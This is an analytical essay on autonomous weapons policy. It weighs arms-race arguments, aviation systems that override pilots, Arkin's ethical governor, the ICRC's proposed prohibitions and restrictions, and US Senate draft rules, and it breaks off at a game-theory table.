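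Funding for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is growing faster than the group itself. It started in late 2025 with $225 million, and Bondar and Mande put the 2027 budget request for it at roughly $54 billion. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon ninety days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

Hegseth's stated reasons are mostly about cost and adaptation. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes him as saying that Ukraine's lesson is the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars. He wants engineers and soldiers to revise equipment together quickly. He also wants masses of cheap drones alongside expensive missiles to "flip the cost exchange", so that an enemy spends more to stop each weapon than the United States spent to build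 it.

Hegseth has also cited rivals as a reason to build autonomous systems. Speaking at SpaceX's site in Texas, he said the United States "must win the strategic competition" in technologies that include them, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*. In June he put one official in charge of most drone programmes at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. In the document that made the change, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), he wrote that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States had been slow to field them.

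Very little of this supports taking the human out of the loop. People can pilot cheap drones, and a ban on weapons that select their own targets would still let the new command buy most kinds of drone. The connection to autonomy is indirect. Each strike takes three to six people, so an army that wants to launch hundreds of thousands of drones will eventually want them to need fewer people.

Critics of the command worry about haste. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Turse that the command's purpose was to cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need. If Murphy is right, the commission's case is weaker, because the commissioners trusted American autonomous weapons on the basis of the Pentagon's rigorous testing and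 criticised Russia for being willing to deploy weapons it had not tested enough.

### What Russia and China are known to have

Russia has used machines with some autonomy in combat. The NSCAI cited uncrewed ground vehicles that Russia sent to Syria, but these had limited autonomous functions and performed poorly. A better example is the V2U, an attack drone Russia has used in Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercial Nvidia computing module. Ukraine is not a neutral source, since it is a party to the war, but it had wreckage to examine.

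It is less certain how autonomous the V2U is in practice. Bondar and Mande call it fully autonomous, yet in the same passage they write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, finds its target and decides how to strike without help. Later, when urging the United States to start experimenting, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the cautious one fits the evidence better. Russia has flown a drone that can do part of the job alone, but nobody has shown publicly how often it does so or how well.

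The evidence about China consists mostly of advertising and statements of ambition. The commission pointed to the Blowfish A3, an armed drone whose maker, Ziyan, advertises it as capable of autonomous lethal strikes, but the advertisement doesn't prove that it is. Ford cited a senior executive at a Chinese defence company who expected AI to be the "brain" of future warfare, and defence ministry officials who wanted to seize the "new commanding heights" of the battlefield. These statements show intent, but American officials talk in much the same way. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”* describes a strategy in which Hegseth made that pledge. China paraded uncrewed aircraft and underwater drones through Beijing in September 2025, but a parade can't show who or what would choose their targets. China also has no recent combat record to examine, since it has not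 fought a major war since 1979.

Hegseth's figure of millions of unmanned systems is even weaker evidence. He gave no source, and the figure counts drones of every kind. Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, most of them flown by human pilots, so a rival could make millions of drones without having any autonomous weapons. The commission's claim that Russia and China probably lack proper legal and safety reviews is also an inference. It is fair to be suspicious because neither country has published a policy like Directive 3000.09, but the commissioners said that any such processes were secret.

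A defence planner might answer that weapons take years to develop, so a country that waits until a rival has a working fleet may have to fight without one. This is a good reason to do research, run trials and build defences against autonomous drones, but a weaker reason to field the weapons first, since a rival's possible success is not evidence that our own are ready.

### Each side citing the other

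Opponents of the weapons have long said that predicting rivals will build them makes it more likely that they will. In 2013 Human Rights Watch warned that if one nation acquired autonomous weapons, others might feel they had to follow. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, disagreed. In *Autonomous Weapons*, Blanchard (2014) pointed out that no major military power was rushing to build them and that the Pentagon had no formal acquisition programme for one. He added that a weapon too crude to tell soldiers from civilians would also be fooled by decoys and choose poor targets, so nobody would gain much from it.

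Blanchard described 2014 accurately, but by 2019 the NSCAI was telling Americans to examine autonomous operations "in light of the choices being made by our strategic competitors", as Breaking Defense (2019) reported. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected that the commission's final report bolstered a belief, already common in Washington, in a long struggle with China for supremacy. In 2026 Bondar and Mande cited Russia's progress as a reason for the United States to hurry.

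Rivals can use the same argument. Within hours of Hegseth's speech, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the new command and a Pentagon request for $74 billion for drones and defences against them. Xinhua drew no conclusion from this, but a Chinese general who wants a larger budget can now cite the American command, just as Hegseth cites adversaries' drone factories. States also copy one another's designs. In March, a senator told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that American forces had just used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, against Iran, and that the drones were reverse-engineered from Iran's own Shahed.

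All this weakens the futility claim in particular. American officials say openly that they are building because of what rivals build, so rivals presumably pay some attention to American programs too.

The NSCAI accepted this reasoning in one case. It wanted the United States, Russia and China each to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such a promise, but argued that a country confident that others were not automating their launch systems would have less incentive to automate its own. They had no such hope for Russian or Chinese promises about autonomous weapons. This distinction is defensible, because automating a nuclear launch endangers the country that does it, so a country gives up little by promising not to, whereas a drone that can hunt targets despite jamming might win a battle. Whether restraint can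 spread therefore depends on what each side would gain by abandoning it.

The reply that this argument is self-fulfilling is weak in the case of Ukraine. Russian and Ukrainian engineers are making drones more autonomous because jammers cut the drones' links to their operators every day, and no American promise would change that. The reply is more convincing about the United States and China, which are not at war and are each arming largely with the other in mind. Even there, it supports an agreement better than it supports giving up the weapons unilaterally, because a Chinese government that feared American autonomous drones would welcome the United States giving them up but might keep its own.

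## The case that machines overriding people save lives

A rule that no machine may override a person would lead to deaths even if no country had rivals. Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with software that takes the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground. By the manufacturer's count, at least 13 pilots are alive because of it. Some had passed out, but others were awake and disoriented, and the software saved them by overriding them.

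People propose limits on machines to protect human beings, so a limit under which those pilots would have died fails at its purpose. Supporters can propose a narrower rule instead, for instance that a person must always be able to cancel what the machine does. But they would have to defend that rule separately, because some aircraft designers have broken it for safety reasons.

### How Auto GCAS works

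Work on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began in 1984. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe its operation in five steps:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft over a digital map of the terrain.
2. The software projects the aircraft's path ahead over that map.
3. It draws a profile of the nearby ground, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
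4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level at the last moment, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

The timing took years to get right. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they had switched off older warning systems that sounded too soon. To find out how late the software could act, test pilots flew at the ground, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The tests put the limit at about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the terrain. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that pilots said the system never stepped in sooner than they would have pulled up themselves.

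The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that doing no harm means the software must not throw the jet out of control or exceed what the airframe and the pilot can stand. Not interfering means staying out of the way while the pilot flies low, drops weapons, dogfights or keeps formation. The software has to prevent crashes only within those limits.

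According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, preventing collisions comes last among the system's priorities because software with a faulty sensor could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. If the software cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that it would leave the pilot alone whenever the danger was in doubt.

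The pilot can cancel a recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Engineers at first let test pilots override the system in every direction, because pilots insisted on having the final say, but changed their minds after flight tests. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, said that a wrong movement lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. On the test aircraft, the engineers therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, though the pilot could still pull harder or switch the system off.

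A complete ban on machines overriding people would forbid all this. A rule that a person must be able to cancel the override would allow it, although a pilot who has fainted can't press the cancel switch, and a conscious one has very little time to think before pressing it.

### Who the system has saved

A controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a pilot flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, estimated that such crashes caused 75% of all F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses. Air Force sources agree on the share of deaths but not on the share of aircraft losses, roughly half of which the Air Force Research Laboratory has attributed to ground collisions. The 75% figure dates from before the Air Force fielded Auto GCAS, so it describes the problem that system was built to solve, not the causes of F-16 deaths today.

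According to Niedober and colleagues, a Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. An unconscious pilot can't respond to an alarm, and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way.

The latest dated count is from 2 December 2026. Tal Galaor, who runs Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, told a conference that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is buying the system for its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals. Galaor may have taken his numbers from it, so the true figure could be higher by now. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

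None of these totals includes the F-22, which carries a different version of the software. The Air Force Safety Center credits that version with three saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases the pilot heard the alarm and pulled up before the software took over.

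Crediting a machine with saving someone means judging what would have happened without it. Two F-16 pilots who blacked out over Nevada in 2020 regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it. The Safety Center concluded that they would have acted too late on their own, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*.

The totals are believable given the earlier death rate. Edwards Air Force Base counts 24 deaths in F-16s that flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, or nearly two a year. Thirteen pilots saved in twelve years is about one a year, and for much of that time many F-16s did not have the system. The FAA VAIL Project claims that Auto GCAS has cut F-16 deaths of this kind to zero. That can't be true of every F-16 pilot, because a member of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's F-16 display team, blacked out and died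 in training in 2018.

Software that takes control from a pilot is easiest to defend when the pilot has fainted and isn't deciding anything, but cases where the pilot is conscious are more relevant. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot flying in cloud over Alaska was watching a display and let the jet roll to 135 degrees, most of the way upside down. It began to dive at about 600 miles an hour. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. The pilot was awake and at the controls, and would probably have died if the software had left them in control.

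In 2001 Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and Judson Brohmer, a photographer, died when their F-16 flew into the ground. Three years earlier, engineers had tested a version of Auto GCAS that covered the F-16's full range of flight, but this jet didn't carry it. The commander of George's old squadron later said the system could have saved them both, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

The long delay had several causes, including money, the limits of early digital maps, and people's attitudes. Koltai and colleagues heard that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash, and came across the saying that such accidents weed out the weak. Skoog said in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that pilots changed their minds within weeks once the F-16 fleet had the system.

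### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airline passengers depend on computers that can override pilots. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, so the computers can block a dangerous command. Engineers call this flight-envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft flies safely.

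Airbus introduced flight envelope protection on the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, the computers won't let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees or load the wings beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. They also prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets as much lift as the wing can safely give. Pilots can't exceed these limits by using more force on the stick, but they can remove most of them by switching off certain computers.

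Boeing gave its 777 and 787 soft limits, which pilots can exceed if they keep pushing or pulling on the controls. The control wheel pushes back when the plane banks past about 35 degrees, and the column gets harder to pull near a stall.

Supporters of hard limits argue that they let a pilot in an emergency use the aircraft's full capability without fear of exceeding it. When Chesley Sullenberger landed an A320 on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds wrecked both engines, he held the stick back through the last seconds, and the computers kept the aircraft from stalling. All 155 people on board survived. American investigators found that this protection helped, but also that it kept the nose slightly lower at touchdown than he was commanding.

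Boeing's approach allows for emergencies its designers did not foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines 747, an older type without such computers, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around five times the force of gravity, twice the Airbus limit. The wings were bent and pieces of the tail broke off, but the crew landed in San Francisco with everyone alive. A hard limit might have stopped them from pulling out in time, but envelope protection might have prevented the roll that began the dive.

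Pilots' organisations lean towards the soft approach. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, wants pilots to be able to take full control when they wish, without needing exceptional strength (*Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy*). An editorial in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Automatic Recovery* (2007) anticipated such complaints, guessing that some would come from Airbus pilots. It replied that unlimited pilot authority had already ended on Airbus aircraft.

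Airbus publishes accident statistics that sort jets into four generations. The third arrived in the early 1980s with electronic displays and flight-management computers, and the fourth added fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection. Airbus reports that fatal accidents from loss of control in flight are about 75% less common per flight in the fourth generation than in the third. Both rates are tiny, and the third generation's is on the order of one such accident in ten million flights.

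Envelope protection can't account for all of that drop. Fourth-generation aircraft are newer on average, and the airlines that buy new aircraft tend to have more money and stricter regulators. Older jets often pass to weaker airlines. Training in recovering from stalls and steep rolls also improved over the same decades. Airbus counts the Boeing 737 MAX as third-generation, which worsens the safety record of the older designs by including two crashes that began when software pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

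The figures also can't be used to decide between Airbus's design and Boeing's, because the fourth generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787. Envelope protection probably prevents some crashes, since engineers designed it to prevent loss of control. But a supporter of human authority could accept everything in the Airbus statistics and still ask for Boeing's version, which lets pilots override the protection. The evidence against banning machine overrides outright is much stronger than the evidence against letting people cancel them.

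### When a person says descend and a machine says climb

A machine can also have authority over people without operating the controls. Airliners carry a device called TCAS, which detects other aircraft on a collision course and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, but a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend, and they did. The DHL crew were also descending, as their own TCAS had instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

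Aviation authorities afterwards made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The advantage of TCAS is that the units on the two aircraft coordinate with each other, which a controller and two crews may not manage in the last half-minute. The authorities did not claim that it is always right.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, use TCAS as a precedent for bringing automatic ground avoidance to small private aircraft. In the report, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, they accept that any safety system may cause harm but argue that regulators should weigh that risk against the deaths the system prevents. Private pilots keep flying into hills even with warning systems on board, partly because they ignore the warnings or switch them off. LeClair, Stone and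 Winiecki still require that pilots be able to disconnect the automatic system and take manual control at once, which they see as compatible with automatic rescue.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Emergency Autoland, a system made by the avionics company Garmin, lands light aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses a suitable airport, announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands and stops the aircraft on the runway. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

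Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 near Denver, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026). The system engaged automatically after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and chose to let the system finish the flight, AIN reported.

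This event is good evidence that the technology works, but it is a weak example of override, because the machine acted before anyone asked and two people who could have taken over then decided not to. The case for Autoland is stronger when a passenger is sitting beside a dead or unconscious pilot. Anyone proposing a rule against machines taking control from people would have to explain what that passenger should do instead. More than 2,000 aircraft had Autoland by August 2026, according to AIN's *Closing in* (2026).

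### Arkin's case for a soldier without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to extend this reasoning to weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers, who often behave badly in combat, though he didn't expect the robots to be perfect.

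Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were roughly twice as likely to have done so. A machine would have no friends to avenge, and because it would not need to protect itself, it could hold fire until it was sure of a target, where a frightened soldier might shoot first.

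He also argued that people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's own computer showed the aircraft climbing. Software might have interpreted that reading without this bias, and if it could have blocked the launch, it might have saved everyone on the airliner.

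Arkin's proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and it forbids firing by default. It checks each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and any breach blocks the attack. It also requires a positive reason to attack, such as an order to engage that kind of target. It then estimates the harm to civilians and blocks the attack unless it finds a weapon and a position that would keep that harm proportionate to the military value.

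A human operator could overrule the governor, but the system would first explain which rule the attack would break and record who gave the order. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible. A flat rule against machines overriding people would outlaw the governor's refusals, including a refusal to strike a hospital on a commander's order, at least until somebody took responsibility for insisting.

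Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when American forces held their fire on a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone also held its fire, because its rules forbade attacks on cemeteries. But the researchers had supplied the facts about where the cemetery was and who the men were. The trial showed that software can apply a rule once it has the facts, but many unlawful killings in war begin with someone getting the facts wrong.

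Removing emotion also removes the pity or doubt that sometimes leads soldiers to spare people whom the law would let them kill. Arkin's machine would spare them only if someone had written a rule for it. He accepted that nobody had yet built a weapon that met his standard, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until somebody did. He opposed a permanent ban because, if the machines came to behave better than soldiers, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths.

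The United States made a broader version of the argument in a 2018 working paper to the CCW on humanitarian benefits. It listed munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves if they miss, software that helps commanders notice civilians, and better estimates of the damage a strike will do. It also listed automated systems for identifying, tracking and attacking targets, which can be more accurate than aiming by hand. It argued that robots reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence, since a commander can risk losing a machine while finding out whether an approaching car is a threat.

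These benefits are plausible, and some are already real, but most don't require a weapon that selects its own targets. A bomblet can disarm itself after a person has chosen where to drop it, and software that spots civilians is just as useful to an officer who approves each strike. Only the benefits of automated targeting clearly require weapons that a ban would prohibit, and the American claim about those benefits depends on Arkin's condition that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

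## The case for banning some systems and regulating the rest

Supporters of a partial ban think that whether a state should ban an autonomous weapon depends on the weapon. Few people feel the same way about Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that shoots down incoming missiles, as they do about a drone that hunts people through a city. The supporters' two-tier approach, which prohibits some weapons and restricts the rest, also partly answers the arms-race objection, because a state that keeps its missile defences and anti-tank drones has less to fear from a rival that breaks the rules.

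### The Red Cross's two tiers

The best-known version of this approach, from the ICRC (2021), would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people. The ICRC (2026) has since worded the second prohibition to cover weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", so an army could not evade the ban by buying a drone to attack tanks and then using it against infantry.

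The prohibitions have different justifications. Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, objected in a speech for the organization to unpredictable weapons mainly because their effects are indiscriminate. A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't confine the harm to military targets. Maurer based the rule against targeting people on ethics as well as the need to protect civilians and fighters who are out of action.

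For all other autonomous weapons, the 2021 position proposes a combination of limits:

- on targets, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature;
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can still exercise judgment and control over a specific attack;
- on the situations in which armed forces use it, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
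- on how people and the machine interact, so that someone supervises it effectively and can intervene and deactivate it in time.

The ICRC did not say how many hours or square kilometres would be too many. Negotiators would have to set those limits, perhaps separately for each kind of weapon.

### Three weapons under the rules

Neither prohibition would cover a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, because it fires at missiles, not people, and navies know how it behaves. It also meets most of the proposed limits, since its range is short and a sailor can stop it. The rules would mainly affect when a captain may leave it in automatic mode. A limit on situations, for example, might require the captain to switch that mode off near friendly ships or a busy airport. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy chaff that the battleship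 *Missouri* had released, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Suppose an army sends a drone to search twenty square kilometres of open country for tanks. The ban on targeting people does not apply, although a hit will probably kill the crew. Whether the drone counts as unpredictable depends on how it performs in tests. If it reliably ignores tractors, it should pass. If its software keeps learning during the mission, it should probably fail, because nobody has tested the version that carries out the attack. If the drone passes, the army could use it only in an area that commanders had checked for civilians, only while that check was still valid, and only with somebody able to call it off.

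That last condition is hard to meet when a drone loses its link, because nobody can then switch it off. Negotiators could require the drone to abandon its attack when it loses contact, which would remove much of its advantage over a piloted one. Or they could accept tight limits on area and time in place of live supervision. The ICRC talks of combining limits, which could allow the second option, but its demand for timely deactivation weighs against it. If a treaty left the matter vague, each army could choose the reading it preferred.

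The drone that hunts people in a city is the easiest case. The first tier prohibits it, however accurate it is. The second tier would probably rule it out too, because a city is full of civilians and a person is not an object that is military by nature. An outright prohibition matters more when circumstances change. A commander may say that a district is now empty, or a manufacturer may say that its software has learned to recognise surrender. If the treaty contained only restrictions, either claim would restart the dispute over whether the drone is allowed. Under a prohibition the drone would stay banned even if both claims were true, though the army could still send a drone with a human pilot down the same street.

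### Why single out weapons that hunt people

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, draws a similar line, but mainly out of concern for how many people a weapon could kill. The institute's essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* sorts autonomous weapons by whether they attack people, crewed vehicles and installations, or other autonomous weapons. Those that attack crewed vehicles worry the institute less, because the targets are more likely to be military and any mass damage would fall on armed forces. The institute also knows of nobody who has advocated prohibiting automated defences on ships.

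Small anti-personnel drones differ from rifles and tanks because killing more people with them need not take more soldiers. One person might launch a hundred thousand drones. The institute therefore classes some of them as weapons of mass destruction. It supposes that a factory could make each one for $100 and that half would fail, then doubles the cost to allow for delivery. That comes to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Such drones could also pick out victims by uniform, ethnic group or face and leave buildings standing, which would make them more tempting to use than a nuclear bomb.

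The $100 price is a guess, and the calculation leaves out most of what defenders would do. Piloted attack drones in Ukraine have typically cost several hundred dollars each, and many miss or are stopped by jamming. But the conclusion holds even at a higher price. If each death cost ten times as much, killing 100,000 people would cost $400 million, roughly the price of four or five modern fighter jets.

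This is also why a ban on anti-personnel weapons alone might do little to weaken a strong state against its rivals. The state could still use autonomous weapons against tanks and warships, and attack infantry with artillery and piloted drones. It would also keep its autonomous defences against drones, which are its best protection if a rival cheats. A major power might even gain from the ban. The institute points out that such powers owe their lead to decades of spending on technology and training, and that weapons improving at the speed of software could wipe out much of that lead. If so, the United States and China both have a selfish reason to support a ban on cheap autonomous anti-personnel weapons that applies to everyone.

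The argument is less reassuring for a country short of soldiers, such as Ukraine, where small drones cause a large share of the casualties.

### Objections from both sides

People who want to ban all autonomous weapons may object that a two-tier treaty would legitimise everything it didn't prohibit. A manufacturer could advertise its tank-hunting drone as compliant with the treaty, even though the airframe, sensors and much of the software would also work in a drone that hunts people.

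But armed forces already regard many of these weapons as lawful, so a treaty restricting the weapons would give those forces little they lacked. The objection would be stronger if a total ban were within reach, but in Geneva in November the word "prohibitions" was removed on the last night. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign, has come to accept a partial ban. Its *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* welcomed the Red Cross's mix of prohibitions and regulation, and remarked that no recent weapons treaty had come about without the ICRC's active help.

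A more serious problem is that some of the dangers come from weapons a partial ban would allow. The Future of Life Institute warns that when autonomous weapons fight one another, an enemy can exploit any weapon whose behaviour it can predict. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons faster and less predictable, and a clash might escalate before anyone could step in. The institute calculates that a 10% rise in the chance of a large nuclear war would kill an expected 500,000 to 150 million people, far more than robots could save by replacing soldiers. The figures are very rough, and nobody knows whether autonomous weapons would raise the chance by 10% or by much less. Still, if escalation is the main danger, drones that fight other drones deserve more attention than they would get under a rule about targeting people.

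Opponents of a treaty object to the word "unpredictable". No complicated program behaves predictably in every situation, so a strict reading would prohibit nearly everything and a loose one nearly nothing. Soon after the ICRC published its recommendations, an expert told Defense One (2021) that debate would turn to what such terms mean. Limiting the rule to what the user can predict would remove part of the difficulty. For example, a drone can vary its route at random to confuse the enemy and still attack only tanks inside a marked area. But no test can include every decoy an enemy will think of, so negotiators would also have to agree on how often a weapon may be wrong.

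Critics on both sides doubt the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects. Russian infantry in Ukraine have attacked on motorcycles and in civilian cars. A drone ordered to destroy any vehicle on a certain road is formally attacking objects, but in practice it is attacking the riders. The ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature would rule this out, since a motorcycle is not military by nature. Yet the ICRC offers that limit only as an example. If negotiators widened it to cover any lawful military target, it would include civilian cars while soldiers were using them, and the ban on targeting people would be much less effective. Each rule depends on the other, and a state negotiating in bad faith could accept the ban while trying to loosen the limit. A software update might also turn a weapon that targets tanks into one that targets people, and outsiders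 would struggle to detect the change.

### The Senate's draft rules

On 10 June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would regulate autonomous weapons without prohibiting any type. The bill would write the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out part of what it requires. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

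Investigators could use those records to find out whether the software misread the scene or the commander sent it to the wrong place. That could help address the worry that nobody could answer for a machine's mistakes. The committee also wanted a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses, because waiting for crashes to reveal faults is slow and dangerous.

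The draft would be effective only if someone tests the weapons properly. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and backed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. This helps explain why the Republican majority accepted a text based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text also included much of a proposal by Mark Kelly of Arizona. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. An American general worried about China would lose few weapons under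 these rules, but they require a means of termination, which raises the same difficulty as the tank-hunting drone that has lost its link.

The House version would instead have required the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, because lawmakers were concerned about AI drawing up lists of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A person who approves a machine's list is formally in the loop but may have little time or information to challenge it.

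The House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House and Senate appeared to be taking different paths to passing it. Smith focuses on the Space Force and does not say whether the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons survived. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous weapons that destroy small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The Senate committee's June draft is therefore good evidence of what senators from both parties could accept, but not of what American law will require.

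### Human control of nuclear launch

The Senate draft's only outright ban is on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a rule in 2023. Liang points out that the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

Rivals have publicly agreed that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, but Russia joined neither statement.

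Neither statement is legally binding, provides for inspections or penalties, or defines human control. Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and nothing obliged Donald Trump to repeat Biden's statement. An act of Congress would bind an American president more firmly, but it wouldn't apply to Xi.

The Lima statement is also narrower than the Western one, which covers both the actions that inform a decision and the decision itself. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles that only software has checked. A person would still make the decision, as Biden and Xi wanted, but that decision may depend almost entirely on whether the software is right.

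Such declarations can still influence governments. A Chinese or American official who wanted to automate nuclear launch would have to argue against a position their own country's leader had taken publicly. Other governments can quote the statement back, and diplomats can use it as the starting point for a more exact agreement. A similar declaration about drones would be harder to get and to keep, because armed forces would give up more by complying.

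## When one side's restraint pays

A state might be better off building autonomous weapons only if its rival builds them, or only if its rival doesn't. People who reject unilateral restraint usually assume that building them is better either way. A simple game between two states shows what follows in each case.

In a simple model, two states each choose whether to build autonomous weapons, without knowing the other's choice. A state's score reflects everything its government cares about, such as security, money and the risk of accidents. Each state scores 3 if both refrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it scores *a* and the other scores *b*. The scores are invented and are based on the assumption that both governments would prefer neither state having the weapons to both having them. Someone who expects the machines to spare civilians, as Arkin did, may reject that assumption.

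| Game | *a* | *b* | Better reply to a rival who refrains | Better reply to a rival who builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | Build (4 against 3) | Build (1 against 0) |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 0 | Refrain (3 against 2) | Build (1 against 0) |
| Chicken | 4 | 1.5 | Build (4 against 3) | Refrain (1.5 against 1) |

### Three versions of the choice

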